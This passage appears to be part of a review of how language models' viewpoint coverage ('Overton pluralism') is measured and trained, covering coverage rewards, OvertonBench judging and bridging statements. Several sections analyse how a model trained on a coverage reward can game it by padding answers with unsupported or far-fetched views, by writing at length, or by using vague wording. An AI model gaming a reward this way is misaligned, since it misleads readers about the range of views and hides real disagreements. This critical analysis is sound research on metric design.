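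*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) measures only how far apart a model's opinions are, with no baseline of human or earlier answers. Seven models answered 100 questions from real chatbot conversations. A language model extracted the atomic opinions, and a program calculated the average distance between their embeddings.

Giving the model a one-sentence role, such as an elementary school teacher, produced most of the diversity gained from personas. Adding age, race, income or a life story helped much less and sometimes reduced diversity. Raising the temperature or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. The model gave about 40 percent fewer opinions with the most detailed personas than with no persona, so longer lists can't explain the gain here, although they could in DOCKETBench.

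Yao also compared two ways of collecting opinions from personas, asking each one follow-up questions and having five discuss the question as a group. On average, 79 percent of the opinion clusters from one method had no close match in the other, compared with about 30 percent for two random halves of the same set of answers. Using both methods therefore widened the pool of opinions more than improving either one.

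These measurements are easy to make because nobody has to collect human opinions, and they work well for comparing prompts. But Yao acknowledges that the score could reward implausible or off-topic opinions. For example, it would rise if a model proposed replacing the city's streets with canals. The score also can't detect when a common view is missing. In *Argument Collapse*, only the comparison with human essays revealed that Gemini's unusually varied arguments left out almost half of what people had argued.

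## Training a model to cover more viewpoints

Once a program can score coverage automatically, developers can train a model to raise its score. Fu, Son and Bogunovic trained four small language models this way in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The risk is that the model learns to write answers that score well but may not help a reader.

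### The reference perspectives and the matcher

The reference set comes from ValuePrism, the dataset of values, rights and duties from Value Kaleidoscope. Fu and colleagues call these "human reference perspectives", but a language model wrote them and people reviewed them. Training therefore doesn't reward a view that people hold if that language model never wrote it down.

Of the 31,028 situations, 16,123 had at least one redundant perspective, such as a legal and a moral version of the same point about property rights. To remove these duplicates, a program flagged similar pairs, and Qwen3 14B voted three times on whether the two perspectives in each pair meant the same thing. If only three or four perspectives remained, Qwen3 wrote more until there were five, and people checked the additions. The share of situations without duplicates rose from 48.0 to 90.8 percent.

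To match an answer to this list, a small model turns each point in the answer and each reference perspective into an embedding, then measures how similar each point is to each reference. Linking each point to its nearest reference worked badly because stock moral and legal phrases made unrelated sentences look alike, and several points could match the same reference. The researchers therefore masked frequent words from the question and accepted a pair only if each was the other's best match and their similarity was at least 0.70. The program removes each accepted pair before looking for the next, so no reference counts twice.

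In a test with paraphrased references, this method got every match in a set right 94.4 percent of the time. Accuracy was 86.7 percent when there were at least as many candidate points as references. That case is closer to training, where a model can list any number of points. The true matches were all deliberate paraphrases, so near misses in a model's own answers may be harder to judge.

### The reward and the update

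Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the reader. The matcher reads only the list. Each answer then gets a reward with three parts:

$$R=R_{\text{coverage}}+R_{\text{uniqueness}}+R_{\text{format}}\le1.5+0.3+0.2$$

The coverage part is 0.3 when coverage is below 20 percent and rises by 0.3 at each of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The uniqueness part depends on the share of listed perspectives that are distinct from one another, and the format part rewards a correctly laid out answer.

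Suppose a model answers the question about the car-free city centre with four distinct points, three of which match the five reference views. Its coverage of 0.60 earns 1.2, and full marks for uniqueness and format bring the reward to 1.7. If the model adds ten more distinct points that nobody in the reference group made, precision falls from 0.75 to 0.21, but the reward stays at 1.7. If one of the ten instead matches a fourth view, the reward rises to the maximum of 2.0. Guessing can therefore raise the reward and does not lower it as long as the guesses differ. The model can reach the maximum without the fifth view because the coverage reward stops rising at 80 percent.

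The update uses a method called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If four well-formatted answers match three, two, two and one of the five views, their rewards are 1.7, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.1. Their values of $A$ are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes gradual.

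### Large gains on familiar material

Fu and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 situations from the same dataset. The score is the average probability an entailment model assigns to an answer supporting the reference perspectives. "Prompted" models were told to discuss several perspectives, while the trained models were not. The OvertonBench columns use a modified judge.

| Model | Own test set, prompted | Own test set, trained | OvertonBench, prompted | OvertonBench, trained |
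|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.0 | | 0.421 | |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | | 0.389 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | | 0.441 | |

On the researchers' own test set, training raised scores by 72 to 115 percent, and all four small models beat GPT-5.4. But the comparison favours the trained models, which had learned from thousands of lists of values, rights and duties. The prompt for the other models suggested historical, technical, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, among others, many of which have no counterpart in the reference set. Prompting them for values, rights and duties would have provided a fairer baseline.

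On OvertonBench's questions, the gains shrink to between 8 and 27 percent. Qwen2.5 3B scores below both GPT-OSS and Modular Pluralism on these questions, although the paper's abstract highlights it for beating them.

The results also depend on the entailment model. With one alternative entailment model and ten reference perspectives, Modular Pluralism averaged 26.0, compared with 25.8 for the trained Qwen2.5 3B and 24.0 for the 1.5B version. This is an exception to the researchers' claim that their models beat Modular Pluralism in every configuration.

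### A different question for OvertonBench's judge

Fu and colleagues scored answers on OvertonBench by having Gemini 2.5 Flash predict the participants' ratings, but they changed its instructions. They say the original prompt has the model judge whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents their view. In their version, the model judges whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion. They also tell it not to mark an answer down just because it includes other views. An answer gets a 4 if the matching view is clear and prominent, and a 3 if that view is diluted or buried.

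They changed the question because the original often favours an answer that takes one side, while their models learn to present many. That is a fair criticism. An answer that sets out all five views on the city centre might get a 3 from every group under the original question and a 4 under the new one, which would raise its coverage from 0 to 1.00. The second result is closer to what Sorensen and colleagues mean by Overton pluralism.

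The change also removes OvertonBench's distinctive feature, which was measuring whether people who hold a view feel represented by an answer. The new score instead measures whether the answer includes the view prominently, as a matcher does. Participants rated how represented they felt, so their ratings can't validate the judge's scores for prominence. The new prompt also omits the person's ratings of other answers, which had been much more useful for predicting ratings than the person's written opinion.

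Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their test adjusts the original and doesn't replace it. Their result of 0.428 for Qwen3 8B therefore can't be compared with the 0.417 that Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported for DeepSeek V3. Asking a few hundred people the new question would show whether the judge answers it well.

### Statements that bridge party factions

Coverage can also be used to check texts that a model revises in response to feedback, without further training. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses it to check statements meant to bridge the factions within Swiss political parties. Language-model agents stand in for 138 members of parliament, drawing on each member's legislative record from 2003 to 2023. For each proposed law, another model reads the positions of one party's agents and writes four candidate statements. The agents rate how well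 each statement represents them, and their comments on the best-rated one guide the next round, for a total of five rounds.

Gudiño-Rosero adapts OvertonBench's score, grouping members into factions by their parliamentary votes and counting a faction as covered if its agents give a mean rating of at least 3.75, slightly below OvertonBench's threshold of 4. After five rounds, the generated statements had clearly better coverage than the party's own press release in 47 of 62 combinations of party and law.

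However, the same agents that scored the statements had guided their revision, while the press releases had no such revision. The ratings are also doubtful for some parties. Gudiño-Rosero compared the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same members' speeches about the laws. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for the centrist party Die Mitte and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. With speech-based ratings, the Liberals' result dropped from improvements on 9 of 10 laws to 3 of 7.

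To stop longer texts from inflating coverage, Gudiño-Rosero limits each generated statement to 200 tokens and scores press releases in full. The limit caps how much a generated statement can gain from length, but it doesn't show how much length affects the score. Scoring the same statements at 100, 200 and 400 tokens would show that. In one example, about a proposed climate fund, length can't explain much of the difference in coverage, because the press release has 122 words in English and the generated statement has 118.

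### Raising coverage without helping the reader

Writing longer answers is the easiest way to raise coverage, as the long lists from personas in DOCKETBench showed. Across the eight models that Shetty and colleagues tested on VITAL with the plain method, the correlation between the number of sentences and coverage is about 0.63 (calculated here from the published averages). But Llama 2 13B covered 19 percent of the values and Qwen2.5 7B covered 32 percent, even though both averaged about 14 sentences.

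Fu and colleagues saw the same problem develop during training. Without the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, but their length levelled off when the reward was included. Coverage was almost the same either way (53.9 and 54.6 on situations with five perspectives), so the extra text added very little. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage reduced the coverage score to 43.7.

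The paper also reports that the trained models write concisely, at about 310 to 350 tokens compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism. This counts only the summary. In the example about playing video games when there is no work to do, the list before the summary is about as long as the summary itself. Leaving the list out of the count makes sense if the reader never sees it, but the model still has to write it.

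Vague wording can also raise coverage. In the climate-fund example, Die Mitte wrote in its press release that the fund could cost up to 9.5 billion francs a year and that the government already spends about 2 billion on climate protection and the energy transition. The generated statement has no figures and calls for "targeted, efficient, transparent, and legally accountable measures". Hardly any faction would object to that, but voters learn less from it. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that a bridging statement can hide disagreements that voters need to see, and suggests that statements list the points on which a party's members differ.

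A model can also add views that few or no people hold. When Fu and colleagues asked a trained model about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it had robbed, the answer listed 13 perspectives, including that the theft might invade the privacy of public officials. The video-game answer listed autonomy, a right to leisure and a right to privacy separately, though all three made the same point, that people may spend their free time as they like. The uniqueness reward discourages repetition, but these examples suggest that it doesn't prevent all of it. The reward also has no effect on a far-fetched view that appears only once.

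Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that OvertonScore always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though longer answers are harder to read and one group's view may put off another group. This is true when a matcher scores coverage, but less true of OvertonBench with human raters, because an added view that annoys a group can pull that group's mean rating below 4.

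### Pairing coverage with validity

As a remedy, Wu and Bodhwani propose reporting coverage together with validity (precision), after removing duplicates. In the city-centre example, the answer padded with ten unsupported points still has a coverage of 0.60, but the padding lowers its validity to 0.21.

Measuring validity requires removing duplicate points, because a model could otherwise raise its score by repeating itself. In the original answer, three of the four points match, so validity is 0.75. If the answer restated view A in five more ways, eight of its nine points would match and validity would rise to 0.89. Merging the repeats would bring it back to 0.75.

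The same idea could improve the training reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a related method for questions with several correct answers. The model gives a set of answers in one reply, and the reward depends on how many are correct, with a separate rule against repeats. If the model is allowed fewer answers than there are correct ones, each wrong answer takes the place of a correct one. A fixed number of points would similarly discourage a model from padding its list of opinions.

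Validity does not penalize vagueness, because a sentence vague enough to match a reference view raises both validity and coverage. It also does not limit length when there are many genuine views, since an answer that explains 25 of them at length can score perfectly on both.

The reference set is the harder problem, because validity treats a view that nobody collected the same as one the model invented. A report can at least flag such a view for a person to check, but a model rewarded for validity would learn to avoid it. With Fu and colleagues' data, the model would learn to stay within a list that another language model wrote. Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording who proposed and approved each viewpoint, recording any disagreement about whether it is defensible, and looking for views that models commonly omit. These steps would make the reference set easier to criticise, but someone still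 has to decide which views belong in it.

### When a short or committed answer is better

Some questions don't call for a survey of opinion. A passenger who must decide before take-off whether to give up a window seat may want one piece of advice. Other users think a second side doesn't deserve to be heard. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues wrote that school vouchers do not have two sides.

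The study, which had 7,434 American participants, also measured how much less people approve of a balanced answer than of one that takes their side. GPT-5.4 answered questions on 20 political issues in three ways: from one side, from the other, and with a short paragraph for each side. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that took the participant's side had an average approval of about 0.75, balanced answers about 0.69, and answers from the opposing side just under 0.50. Balance lowered approval much more on some issues, by as much as 26 percent among conservatives on abortion.

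These results support balanced answers from a chatbot that doesn't know the user's position, because a committed answer will often take the side the user disagrees with. They also show that an answer can include opposing views without being long. But each balanced answer had only two sides, so the study doesn't show how readers would react to six or ten.

Defenders of Overton pluralism can reply that it doesn't require many views on every question. Sorensen and colleagues define the window to exclude unreasonable views, so a question with one defensible answer needs only that answer. Fu and colleagues limit their case to questions with several reasonable answers, especially requests for advice. They argue that a confident answer to such a question can distort the user's own judgment. They cite Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), who found that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but still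 influenced people.

This reply works for settled questions but not for the passenger, who faces a real disagreement and has little time. Wu and Bodhwani accept that a single broadly acceptable response can be useful when a system has to choose an action. An answer could also recommend something and then give the main reason people disagree. Such an answer would score poorly on coverage, so a model trained only to raise coverage would learn not to write it.

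Another option is to have each answer commit to one perspective and preserve the range across many answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proposes a training objective that sets a target share for each perspective and penalises the model for departing from those shares. A perspective with a target share never disappears completely, however strongly training favours reward, but it can become very rare. In the limit, a perspective's share is proportional to $q\,e^{\eta r}$, where $q$ is its target share, $r$ is the best reward available for expressing it, and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. With two perspectives at targets of 50 percent each, a reward gap of 1 and $\eta=5$, the less rewarded one appears in 0.7 percent of answers. Even if both stayed at 50 percent, each user would still read only one of them.
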